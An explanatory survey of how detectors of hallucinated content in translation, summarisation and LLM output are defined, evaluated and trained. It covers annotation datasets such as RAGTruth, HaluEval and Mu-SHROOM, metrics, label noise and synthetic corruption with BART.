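# Detecting hallucinated content in neural sequence generation: how detectors are built, what they learn from and what they miss

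## What is hallucinated content, and what does a detector decide?

A neural sequence generator is a program that uses a trained neural network to write text. Examples include translation systems, summarisers and large language models (LLMs) like those behind chat assistants. The output is usually fluent, but some of it has no support in the document being translated or summarised, or in established facts. Researchers call this hallucinated content. A detector is a procedure that gives an output, or part of it, a score for how likely it is to be hallucinated.

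"Hallucination" is a loose metaphor. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trace the term to systems that filled in ungrounded details, sometimes by design. They mention the complaint that it makes programs sound human, but keep the term because it points to something important.

Search tools and larger models have not eliminated hallucination. On *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and 60% without. The benchmark is deliberately hard and stronger models have come out since, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often models hallucinate in everyday use.

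### Writing one token at a time

Generators work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "Un", "der" and "stand", each of which may be a token. The list of possible tokens usually comes from byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates on the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", and replacing it with a new symbol, "d", gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

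Given an input x (a Chinese sentence, a news article, a question), the generator writes an output y = y₁, y₂, …, yₙ from left to right. At position t the network computes p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), the probability of each possible next token given the input and the tokens so far. The program takes the likeliest token, or draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step, a loop that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through token by token. The probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

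p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Every factor depends on the input, but none measures whether the input supports the token. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability as the next word, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. Random sampling will sometimes pick "Bonn", and the sentence will be just as fluent.

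Training does not fix this by itself. Summarisers learn by maximising the probability of human-written reference summaries word by word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this does not necessarily reward sticking to the source. The references can even teach a model to add unsupported content. In the BBC news dataset they studied, the reference summary is the sentence that introduces the article, and annotators found that 76.9% of these references contained content that the article did not support.

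Training a model only on correct text would not prevent hallucination either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on a model's errors that applies even to a model trained this way. The bound concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first training stage should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are well-formed dates, but they are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

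### Faithful to the source, true to the world

An output is faithful if it agrees with the source in the generator's input, and factual if it agrees with facts about the world. An output can be either one without the other.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a summariser that wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" when the article referred only to "Mr Juncker". His title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the reverse case, a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a user asks where the Games took place according to that document, "Cape Town" is a faithful answer, though false. Bang and colleagues count "Paris" as a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the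 document, even though it is true. This definition makes sense for a user who wants to know what a contract contains rather than what it ought to contain.

Maynez and colleagues distinguished two kinds of unfaithful text in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents the source's content, and an extrinsic hallucination adds content that the source does not support. *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with one machine translation. Writing "Jerry" instead of "Mike" is intrinsic, and adding "happily", which corresponds to no word in the source, is extrinsic. The paper's definition excludes paraphrases, anything a reader could infer from the source, and omissions, so a translation that drops half the sentence can be bad without containing hallucinated content.

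Estimates of how much extrinsic content is true depend a good deal on the counting method. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were erroneous. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries by another model, BART, and found 441 additions that were true and 421 that were not. The difference in generators may explain some of this gap. But Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole and counted it as factual only when all three annotators agreed, so a true date could be counted as erroneous because of a false name in the same summary. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately.

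Bang and colleagues propose a rival definition that reserves "hallucination" for conflict with what the model had access to, so an extrinsic hallucination is text inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. After the Paris Games that is false, but on their view it is not a hallucination, because the model reproduced its data correctly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits this position to Augenstein and colleagues. Its appeal is that it needs no outside authority on what is true, but it is hard to apply because training data differ from model to model. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. Most detection work compares outputs with evidence that people can look up.

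### Input, output, evidence, verdict

In *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe the task in terms of the input x, the output y and the evidence E available for checking. Relative to E, a statement in y is supported, contradicted or undetermined. E can be the source document, passages from a search, or world knowledge as of a given date. The date matters because evidence from 2023 supports the Tokyo answer, while evidence from late 2024 contradicts it.

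Hallucinated content is text that the chosen evidence does not support, whether the evidence contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. Changing the evidence can change the verdict on the same text. For example, Juncker's title is undetermined if the evidence is only the article, but supported if an encyclopedia is added.

Many detectors give only two outcomes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that returns 0 for a truthful response and 1 for a hallucinated one. Such a detector has to put undetermined statements in one of the two classes. Cao and colleagues grouped entities that a web search could neither prove nor disprove with the false ones. A detector that looks only for contradictions would treat undetermined statements as truthful, and so would not flag "happily".

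### What gets the verdict

One of the summarisers that Maynez and colleagues ran received an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Its summary referred to "Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election". The correct output from a detector depends on the unit of text it labels.

A detector that judges the whole response as one unit gives it a single label. Labeling a summary "hallucinated" is enough to block it, but does not help an editor repair it.

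A claim is one statement that a checker can assess by itself. This summary contains perhaps four: the politician's name is Zac Goldwin, he sought Labour's nomination, the election was in 2016, and it was for mayor of London. The article supports only the last. It contradicts the claim about Labour and does not give the year, although 2016 is correct. So three of the four claims lack support. If "the 2016 London mayoral election" counts as a single claim, all three claims lack support, so the result depends on how the text is divided into claims.

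A span is a continuous stretch of the output, here "Goldwin", "Labour's" and "2016". Spans show where the hallucinated content is, but annotators disagree about where they start and end. One may well mark "Zac Goldwin" where another marks only the surname. Belikova and Rykov compared annotators on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a public test set. In 22.3% of the pairs of markings that differed, one annotator's spans were contained in the other's.

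A token-level detector labels each token in the output as hallucinated or not, which is the task Zhou and colleagues set. Some errors are hard to label this way. If the source means "this is not a book" and the translation is "this is a book", the mistake is a missing word, so there is no wrong token to mark, and Zhou and colleagues mark "this is" instead.

Verdicts on spans can usually be combined into a verdict on the whole response, because a response with one hallucinated span counts as hallucinated. Getting from a response-level verdict to the span takes a further step to locate the error. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five LLMs name nonexistent software packages when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%, though not significantly above two of the others) but the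 lowest rate per response (2.15%). This is mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts, and refusals lower the rate per response.

### Access to the generator

Detectors also differ in what they need from the generator. A black-box detector uses only the text. A grey-box detector also uses token probabilities, the factors in the product above. A white-box detector can also use the network's internal activations, including the hidden states, which are the vectors the network computes for each token at each layer.

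A detector's access to the generator often depends on what a company chooses to expose. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 gave users neither output probabilities nor hidden states, so they needed a version of their method that worked from text alone. Authors draw the boundaries between access categories differently. Belikova and Rykov, for example, classify probability methods as white-box. Some detectors get around limited access by running a separate open model over the text and using that model's activations. Belikova and Rykov want authors to report this, since the signal no longer comes from the generator that wrote the text.

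Access to the generator is separate from access to evidence. A black-box detector may have the full source document to compare with, and a white-box detector may have no evidence.

### Scores and mistakes

Most detectors produce a score that is higher when hallucination is more likely, and flag everything that scores above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated, and one threshold gives the following results.

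| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here and drops sharply if either one is poor. Accuracy is less informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 80 of these answers correctly.

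Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If a stricter setting flagged only 12 answers, 10 of them hallucinated, precision would rise to 0.83 and recall would fall to 0.50. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, so it can drop sharply where they are rare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags, as the threshold varies across its full range. The area under it equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores above a random correct one, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows. The 100 answers above form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. A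 perfect ordering gives 1.0 and a random one gives 0.5, whatever the share of hallucinated answers, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Anyone who deploys a detector still has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not show where to set it.

### Where the score can come from

Some signals measure how well the output matches evidence, either the source or documents from a search. A classifier can also learn from labelled examples which words tend to lack support. Other signals come from the generator itself, such as its token probabilities, the confidence it states in words, the agreement between its answers when it is asked the same question several times, and its hidden states and attention patterns. These are easier to use when no source exists, but they describe the generator rather than the facts. A generator can give the same wrong answer every time, and Belikova and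 Rykov call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

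## Where do labelled examples of hallucination come from?

Measuring a detector's precision or AUROC requires outputs already labelled as hallucinated or not, and training a detector on examples requires many more. Researchers get these labels from people who mark errors in real outputs, from models prompted to write false answers, from automatic comparison with a known answer, and from LLMs used as annotators. Human labels are the most trusted and the most expensive, but they also contain many mistakes.

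### People marking real outputs

Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 articles for their study of BBC summaries. They trained annotators fluent in English through two pilot studies, using articles that were not in the final set. The annotators then marked the unfaithful spans in each summary.

Zhou and colleagues did the same for translation. They ran 250 Chinese sentences, 150 from patents and 100 about COVID-19, through two translation systems. Three bilingual annotators saw the source, a correct English translation and the machine translation, without knowing which system had produced it. They first looked for words that the source did not support. They labelled a translation incomprehensible if they could not understand it at all, and faithful if everything in it followed from the source. Each token's final label was the one that at least two annotators chose.

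The guidelines covered many details. Annotators were to mark as few words as possible. If the correct translation was "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John" and the machine wrote "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John", they were to mark only "and" and the second "likes". They were also to ignore the subject area of a sentence. The Chinese word for "chest" can also mean "breast", so "My breast hurt badly today" counted as a faithful translation of a sentence about chest pain.

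Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would match if annotators picked labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues got about 0.56 for tokens and 0.67 for sentences. On the BBC summaries, they got about 0.8 for tokens.

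That gap makes the translation labels look much worse than they are. In the output of one translation system, about 18% of tokens were hallucinated, so two annotators labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.18² + 0.82² = 70% of tokens. The kappa of 0.58 for that system implies that pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 88%. For one of the summarisers, 46% of tokens were hallucinated, chance agreement was about 50%, and a kappa of 0.81 implies agreement on roughly 91%. Kappa counts only agreement beyond chance, so although these agreement rates are close, it is lower for the translations, largely because hallucination is rarer there and chance agreement is therefore higher.

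Some of the disagreement was real, though. Zhou and colleagues suspect that annotators had trouble telling an ungrammatical translation from a hallucinated one and did not always understand the patents. Rewording also makes labelling harder. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that people agreed less about faithfulness when a summary rephrased its article freely than when it mostly copied sentences.

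### Larger collections and longer sources

Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses in this setting by giving 2,965 inputs to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The inputs were 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 sets of data about restaurants and nightlife venues, and 943 news articles to summarise.

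The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. Two of them marked each response, with a third review if they differed considerably. Some errors are easy to miss. For example, one model's response gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the time for the best 3D ultrasound pictures. The passage recommended those weeks for the scan, but put the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks.

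The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. It is easier to agree that a response contains an error than to agree on which words are wrong. Neither percentage is corrected for chance. Since 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination, chance agreement on responses would be about 51%, which gives a response-level kappa of roughly 0.83.

The 43.1% figure depends on what counts as hallucination. Some models treated an empty field in the restaurant data as "no", and Niu and colleagues counted that as hallucination. They also counted unsupported statements that may well be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. They gave both kinds an extra tag so that users with a different definition can remove them. The rate was 68.6% for the restaurant descriptions and 29.1% for the questions.

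Long sources make human labels much less reliable. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three models. Its source texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 for the questions in RAGTruth. Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence, and an answer was counted as unfaithful if even one sentence was unsupported. An answer about the Battle of Gettysburg was counted as unfaithful because it gave a figure of over 50,000 casualties that was not in the source.

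After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, that figure should be at least 92%, so annotators must be getting some of the same sentences wrong. Extra votes therefore help less than they would if mistakes were independent. Chen and colleagues began with two votes per sentence and went to four and then six when annotators disagreed. Later they used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from their agreement with the others, dropped the weakest annotators, and collected three votes on each remaining answer. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.46.

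Part of the difficulty is deciding how much background knowledge to allow. One answer described Pete Docter as the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gave only his surname. The guidelines required the label "Not Mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. As with Juncker's title, an annotator who knows who Docter is could easily fail to flag the added detail.

### Keeping the disagreement

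Most datasets reduce several annotators' opinions to one label, but Mu-SHROOM, the test set for a 2025 competition, keeps them all. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took outputs in 14 languages from LLMs trained to follow instructions and asked 43 teams to find the hallucinated spans. For Mu-SHROOM's predecessor, which Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, five annotators labelled each of 4,000 outputs from translation, paraphrasing and definition-writing systems.

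Mu-SHROOM's labels apply to individual characters. ODESIA's catalogue entry for the data, *Mu-SHROOM 2025 ES* (2025), lists "hard" labels, which are yes or no, and "soft" labels, which allow degrees, along with a code for each annotator. The soft labels make it possible to reward a detector for giving intermediate scores where people were unsure.

The English test set has 154 outputs and 1,665 sets of annotations, or nearly eleven per output. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator as if they were a detector, using the majority of the other annotators as the reference. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters, but only 0.29 when the spans had to match exactly. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.3 on this data may therefore be doing about as well as a person.

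### Conversations with real users

Researchers chose the inputs for the datasets described so far. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead used a public archive of one million conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, has 400 conversations, each with two questions and two responses, for a total of 800 responses.

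Three annotators with computing degrees independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.591. One of them labelled the other 200 alone. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 responses (31.4%), and the rate reached 60% for mathematics and number problems. In one case, the model worked through a bat-and-ball puzzle and concluded that the bat cost minus 50 cents.

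Ren and colleagues define hallucination broadly. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model instead described what amphetamine is, they counted the response as a hallucination because it did not answer the question, even though nothing in it was unsupported. They put 85 of the 251 hallucinations in this category, conflict with the user's input. Without those 85, the hallucination rate would be about 21%.

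The sample is also less natural than its source. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, removed unsafe ones and those with redacted names, and left out story writing and coding because these are hard to judge objectively. The models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The questions are still closer to what people ask than those in most benchmarks.

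### Telling a model to write something false

Human annotators spend much of their paid time reading correct text, so it is cheaper to have a model write the errors. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to produce 30,000 false outputs, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For question answering, they gave ChatGPT the question, the right answer and the relevant background text, and asked for an answer that sounded plausible but was wrong. When the right answer was "U.S. Highway 60", a suitable false one was "U.S. Highway 70".

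ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each output, one from a single long instruction and one from instructions given in stages. It then picked the more plausible of the two. That version is labelled false because ChatGPT was told to write something false. Chen and colleagues point out that either label can be wrong, since a model may not follow the instruction and the supposedly correct examples can contain hallucinations.

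HaluEval also has a smaller part with human labels. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer about 52,000 user queries three times each and kept the 5,000 with the least similar answers. Three people labelled each response. They came from a group of thirty whose trial labels had matched the researchers' own most closely. Agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.811, and 977 responses, or 19.5%, contained hallucinations. This figure depends on the selection step, which favours queries on which ChatGPT contradicted itself and so probably leaves out many errors that ChatGPT repeats every time.

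Errors that a model writes on request are also much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the errors were written on request, but only 0.671 on the RAGTruth questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. This is probably because HaluEval's false answers also differ from the true ones in style.

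### HaluBench: free generation or altered answers?

HaluBench is a collection of about 15,000 answers, each with a question and a source text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) treats it as a set of freely generated answers that an LLM judge labelled afterwards. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, gives a different account of where the false answers come from.

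HaluBench has six parts. Four of them cover reading passages (some on American football), company finances, COVID-19 research and biomedical abstracts. For each of these four, Ravi and colleagues kept 500 correct answers and used GPT-4o to make false versions of another 500, a form of synthetic corruption. They prompted it to change the correct answer subtly so that it would be wrong but still look valid. In one example, the Kansas City Chiefs kicked the longest field goal of the game, at 42 yards, and the false answer is "Rams", whose kicker made one from 41.

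The fifth part is 10,000 question-answering examples from HaluEval, whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. Only the sixth part, 900 responses from RAGTruth, contains natural outputs, and 160 of these are hallucinated. The great majority of HaluBench's false answers were therefore written deliberately, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector can find errors that models make by accident. This matters for Hussain and Kantarcioglu's *PARALLAX*, which relies on HaluBench as one of its two tests of natural behaviour.

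Expert annotators checked the altered answers in 50 examples from each of the four parts and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. However, the paper's table of hallucinated examples includes "rRT-PCR test" as the answer to what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19, even though the accompanying passage names that test. The error could be in the table rather than in the data.

A model used to alter answers can also leave its own traces in them. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark for financial chatbots, contains false statements made by changing a few key words in faithful dialogues. GPT-4o made all of these changes in the training set, while the test set uses both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A detector that had only learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's edits should do worse on the examples Gemini altered.

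### Comparing with a known answer

If a question has a known answer, a program can label any number of responses with almost no effort. This works best for short factual questions and is of little use for long summaries, which can be correct in many ways.

The main problem is that correct responses may not match the reference. In AmbigQA, a set of about 12,000 ambiguous questions, a question can have several valid answers, depending on how it is read. Annotators wrote out the possible readings with an answer for each, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) grades responses against all of them. With only one reference answer, a correct response based on a different reading would be labelled "hallucinated".

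Chen and colleagues used the crudest form of comparison, counting shared words, only to choose what to annotate. They picked questions on which their largest model's answer shared almost no words with the reference, expecting many hallucinations. Annotators judged only 35% of all three models' answers to those questions unfaithful. Word overlap compares an answer with a reference, while faithfulness compares it with a source text, but treating low overlap as a label for hallucination would still have produced many false alarms.

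### Language models as annotators

An LLM can judge an answer against its source for a tiny fraction of what a person costs. For HalluRAG, a dataset that *LUMINA* (2025) uses for testing, GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, three smaller models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, which people then verified. Some teams copy the human process more closely. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system for the Mu-SHROOM competition in which one LLM marked suspicious spans and three others voted on them. The system came first in Arabic and Basque.

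On TRIVIA+, a judge's verdicts matched the final human labels 74.9% of the time, close to the 77% for a single annotator, although the two figures come from different checks. Most of the judge's errors were faithful answers that it flagged as unfaithful. It flagged 82% of the unfaithful answers, but about 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Voting reduces mistakes that annotators make independently, but running the same judge again will mostly repeat its mistakes.

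### What wrong labels do to a detector

TRIVIA+ includes deliberately noisy labels so that researchers can measure the harm that label noise does. One set consists of the LLM judge's verdicts. Another imitates a badly trained annotator by picking annotators at random and using their labels wherever they differed from the final ones. A third imitates poor quality control by replacing final labels at random with a label that some annotator gave. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also flipped labels at random. They set the simulated noise at 15%.

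Wrong labels in a test set distort a detector's measured accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors on the same answers, measured against three sets of labels.

| Detector | Human labels | LLM judge's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three worked examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.656 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Comparison of repeated answers | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.578 |
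| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.605 |

The first two detectors score very well on the judge's labels because they are variants of that judge, so their scores mostly measure agreement between versions of the same judge. Testing any LLM judge on labels from a similar LLM is likely to inflate its score in the same way.

Flipping labels at random lowered every score. If a detector has accuracy a and a share f of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy should be a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f. The two LLM judges roughly matched this formula. For the first, it predicts 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15 = 0.667, close to the measured 0.656. The comparison of repeated answers scored about 0.10 below its predicted accuracy, and the fine-tuned model about 0.05 below. Noise that imitates human annotators lowered scores less, with the first judge scoring 0.716 and 0.684. Chen and colleagues suspect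 that people disagree mainly on hard cases, where the detector was often already wrong, so some of the changed labels raise its score.

Wrong labels in the training data had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 with clean labels to between 0.631 and 0.643 with noisy ones, and judges given only a few examples in their prompt hardly changed. Randomly flipped labels gave the lowest F1, and Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between random and realistic noise. These training results do not support the claim in their introduction that realistic noise hurts detection significantly while random noise does not, though that claim would fit earlier findings on text classifiers.

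## How is a detector trained on artificially corrupted text?

Wrong training labels did only modest harm on TRIVIA+, so labels that take almost no effort to produce may be worth having even if some are wrong. Zhou and colleagues produce such labels through synthetic corruption, in which a program alters correct text and labels the altered words itself, since it still has the original. They needed human labels only to test the finished detector and, for translation, to choose settings on a further 50 sentences.

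### Blanking out words and refilling them

The training data is made from pairs of a source and a correct output, such as a Chinese sentence with its English translation or a BBC article with its one-sentence summary. The program removes some words from the correct output and passes the rest to BART, used here for its original purpose of restoring damaged text. BART has no access to the source, so it fills each gap with words that read well, whether or not the source supports them.

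For each sentence, the program randomly chooses what share of the words to blank out, up to 60% for translations and 40% for summaries. It also swaps some words for random ones and inserts extra blanks, so that BART adds content as well as replacing it.

The labels come from edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The program finds the edits that turn BART's version back into the original, and labels a token as hallucinated if it has to be deleted or replaced.

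Suppose the correct translation is "The mayor said the bridge will open in May". The program turns it into "The mayor ___ the ___ bridge will open in ___", where the middle blank is an extra one that replaces no word. BART might return "The mayor stated the new bridge will open in June". Changing this back to the original takes three edits.

| Word in BART's version | Edit | Label from edit distance | Correct label |
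|---|---|---|---|
| stated | replace with "said" | hallucinated | faithful |
| new | delete | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| June | replace with "May" | hallucinated | hallucinated |

The other seven words match the original and get the label "faithful". The label on "stated" is wrong, because it means the same as "said" here.

Labelling by edit distance can also miss errors. If BART drops the "not" from "this is not a book", restoring the original only requires inserting a word, so no word in the corrupted sentence gets a hallucination label. Zhou and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong, but found the labels overall good enough to train on.

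### Training the classifier

For translation, the detector starts as XLM-R, a network pretrained on text in many languages. For summaries it starts as RoBERTa, which is pretrained on English. The network reads the source and the corrupted output as one sequence and gives each output token a probability p of being hallucinated. Training minimises

L = L_pred + α · L_mlm

L_pred is the penalty for wrong labels. A token labelled hallucinated adds −log p, and a token labelled faithful adds −log(1 − p). For "June" in the example, the penalty is 0.11 if the network gives p = 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives p = 0.1.

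L_mlm is the loss from a second training task, in which the network guesses hidden words in a source and its correct output. Zhou and colleagues leave out the corrupted version because its false words would lead to wrong guesses. They found that adding this task improved detection. The weight α is 0.6 for translation and 0.5 for summaries.

During training, the input for L_pred also includes the reference, which is the correct output. The network could learn to compare the corrupted text with the reference word by word and ignore the source. This would be useless in practice, where there is no reference. To make the comparison unreliable, Zhou and colleagues drop random tokens from the reference, at a rate of 0.3 for translation and 0.5 for summaries.

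A detector for translation can also be trained on corrupted paraphrases of the reference. A translation system might render the same Chinese sentence as "The bridge will open in May, the mayor said", and BART might then change "May" to "June". Only "June" is labeled as a hallucination, whereas a word-by-word comparison with the reference would also flag words that had only moved. Paraphrasing raised F1 on one system's translations from 0.637 to 0.658.

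The same method failed on summaries. When another summariser generated the paraphrases, F1 on one system's summaries fell from 0.617 to 0.382. Zhou and colleagues attributed the drop to unsupported content that the summariser added and the program then labelled faithful. Leaving the reference out of training altogether also worked badly for summaries.

### How well it found real errors

The test outputs came from two translation systems and four summarisers, and people had labelled every token. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tried simple baselines that flag a word if it has no counterpart in the source. One looks for the same word, another also accepts dictionary synonyms, and a third uses an automatic word aligner. The table gives the best baseline for each system. The last column is the F1 from flagging every token, which is 2s / (1 + s) if a share s of the tokens is hallucinated.

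| System | Hallucinated tokens | Detector | Best baseline | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, standard Transformer | 18.1% | 0.658 | 0.295 | 0.307 |
| Translation, mBART | 11.1% | 0.419 | 0.099 | 0.200 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46.1% | 0.637 | 0.595 | 0.631 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9% | 0.659 | 0.637 | 0.692 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 46.7% | 0.617 | 0.587 | 0.637 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 37.5% | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.546 |

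On translation, the detector's F1 is more than double that of any baseline. But the published figures imply that it found only about 36% of the hallucinated tokens from mBART, the better of the two translators.

The detector's F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.66 on summaries are much less impressive than they look, because flagging every token would have scored higher on two of the four systems. The detector does better than chance. On PtGen's summaries, 57% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 46% of all tokens, which is a small improvement for someone who has to check the flags.

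Zhou and colleagues raised F1 on summaries to between 0.565 and 0.694 by flagging any token that either the detector or the synonym baseline flagged. But this combination flagged about 83% of PtGen's tokens, and on every system its F1 was within 0.02 of the F1 from flagging every token.

They suspect that RoBERTa's input limit hurt the detector's performance. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, so the program cut an average of 158 tokens from each article. A name that appears only in the missing part looks unsupported, which would fit the detector's tendency to flag too much. Word matching is also easier on summaries, because source and output are in the same language and most hallucinated words are nouns.

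### Using the labels to train a translator

Zhou and colleagues also used the detector to clean up training data. They had only 870 translated sentences from Chinese patents, but 2.9 million untranslated ones. In self-training, one model translates the untranslated text, and a second model learns from these translations as well as the human ones. The second model can also learn the first one's mistakes, such as "first capital" where the correct translation was "first resistors".

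Zhou and colleagues kept bad sentence pairs, which are usually discarded, but ignored the training loss on the tokens that the detector flagged, so the second translator could still learn from the rest. BLEU, which scores word overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, rose from 19.31 to 20.32. The share of flagged tokens in the new translator's output fell from 10.00% to 6.37%. Deleting the flagged words from the training text worked less well, probably because it left too many ungrammatical sentences.

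The drop in flagged tokens is weak evidence of less hallucination, because the same detector determined which tokens to ignore and was then used to measure the result. The new translator may have learned to avoid what this detector flags while making other errors as often as before. The BLEU gain does not depend on the detector, but BLEU measures overall quality, not hallucination specifically.

In a similar experiment on summaries, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a summariser while ignoring the loss on words that their detector flagged as unsupported. The share of words flagged in new summaries fell from 32.2% to 23.7%. Seven people also rated summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" ratings rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. So the technique can reduce errors that people notice, although this detector was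 trained on human labels, not synthetic corruption.

### Corruption by rule

FactCC, an earlier detector, was trained on text corrupted by hand-written rules instead of a network. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) took sentences from news articles and changed each in one of four ways: swapping a name for another from the same article, swapping a number, swapping a pronoun, or adding or removing "not". One rule turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The correct examples were unchanged sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back.

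This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them false. BERT, another pretrained network, was trained on them to take an article and one sentence as input and label the whole sentence true or false.

Rules avoid the problem with "stated", since swapping a name or adding "not" nearly always changes the meaning, and the paraphrases teach the classifier that rewording is harmless. But the training data contain only errors that somebody thought to write a rule for. When Kryściński and colleagues looked at FactCC's mistakes, most involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce by rule.

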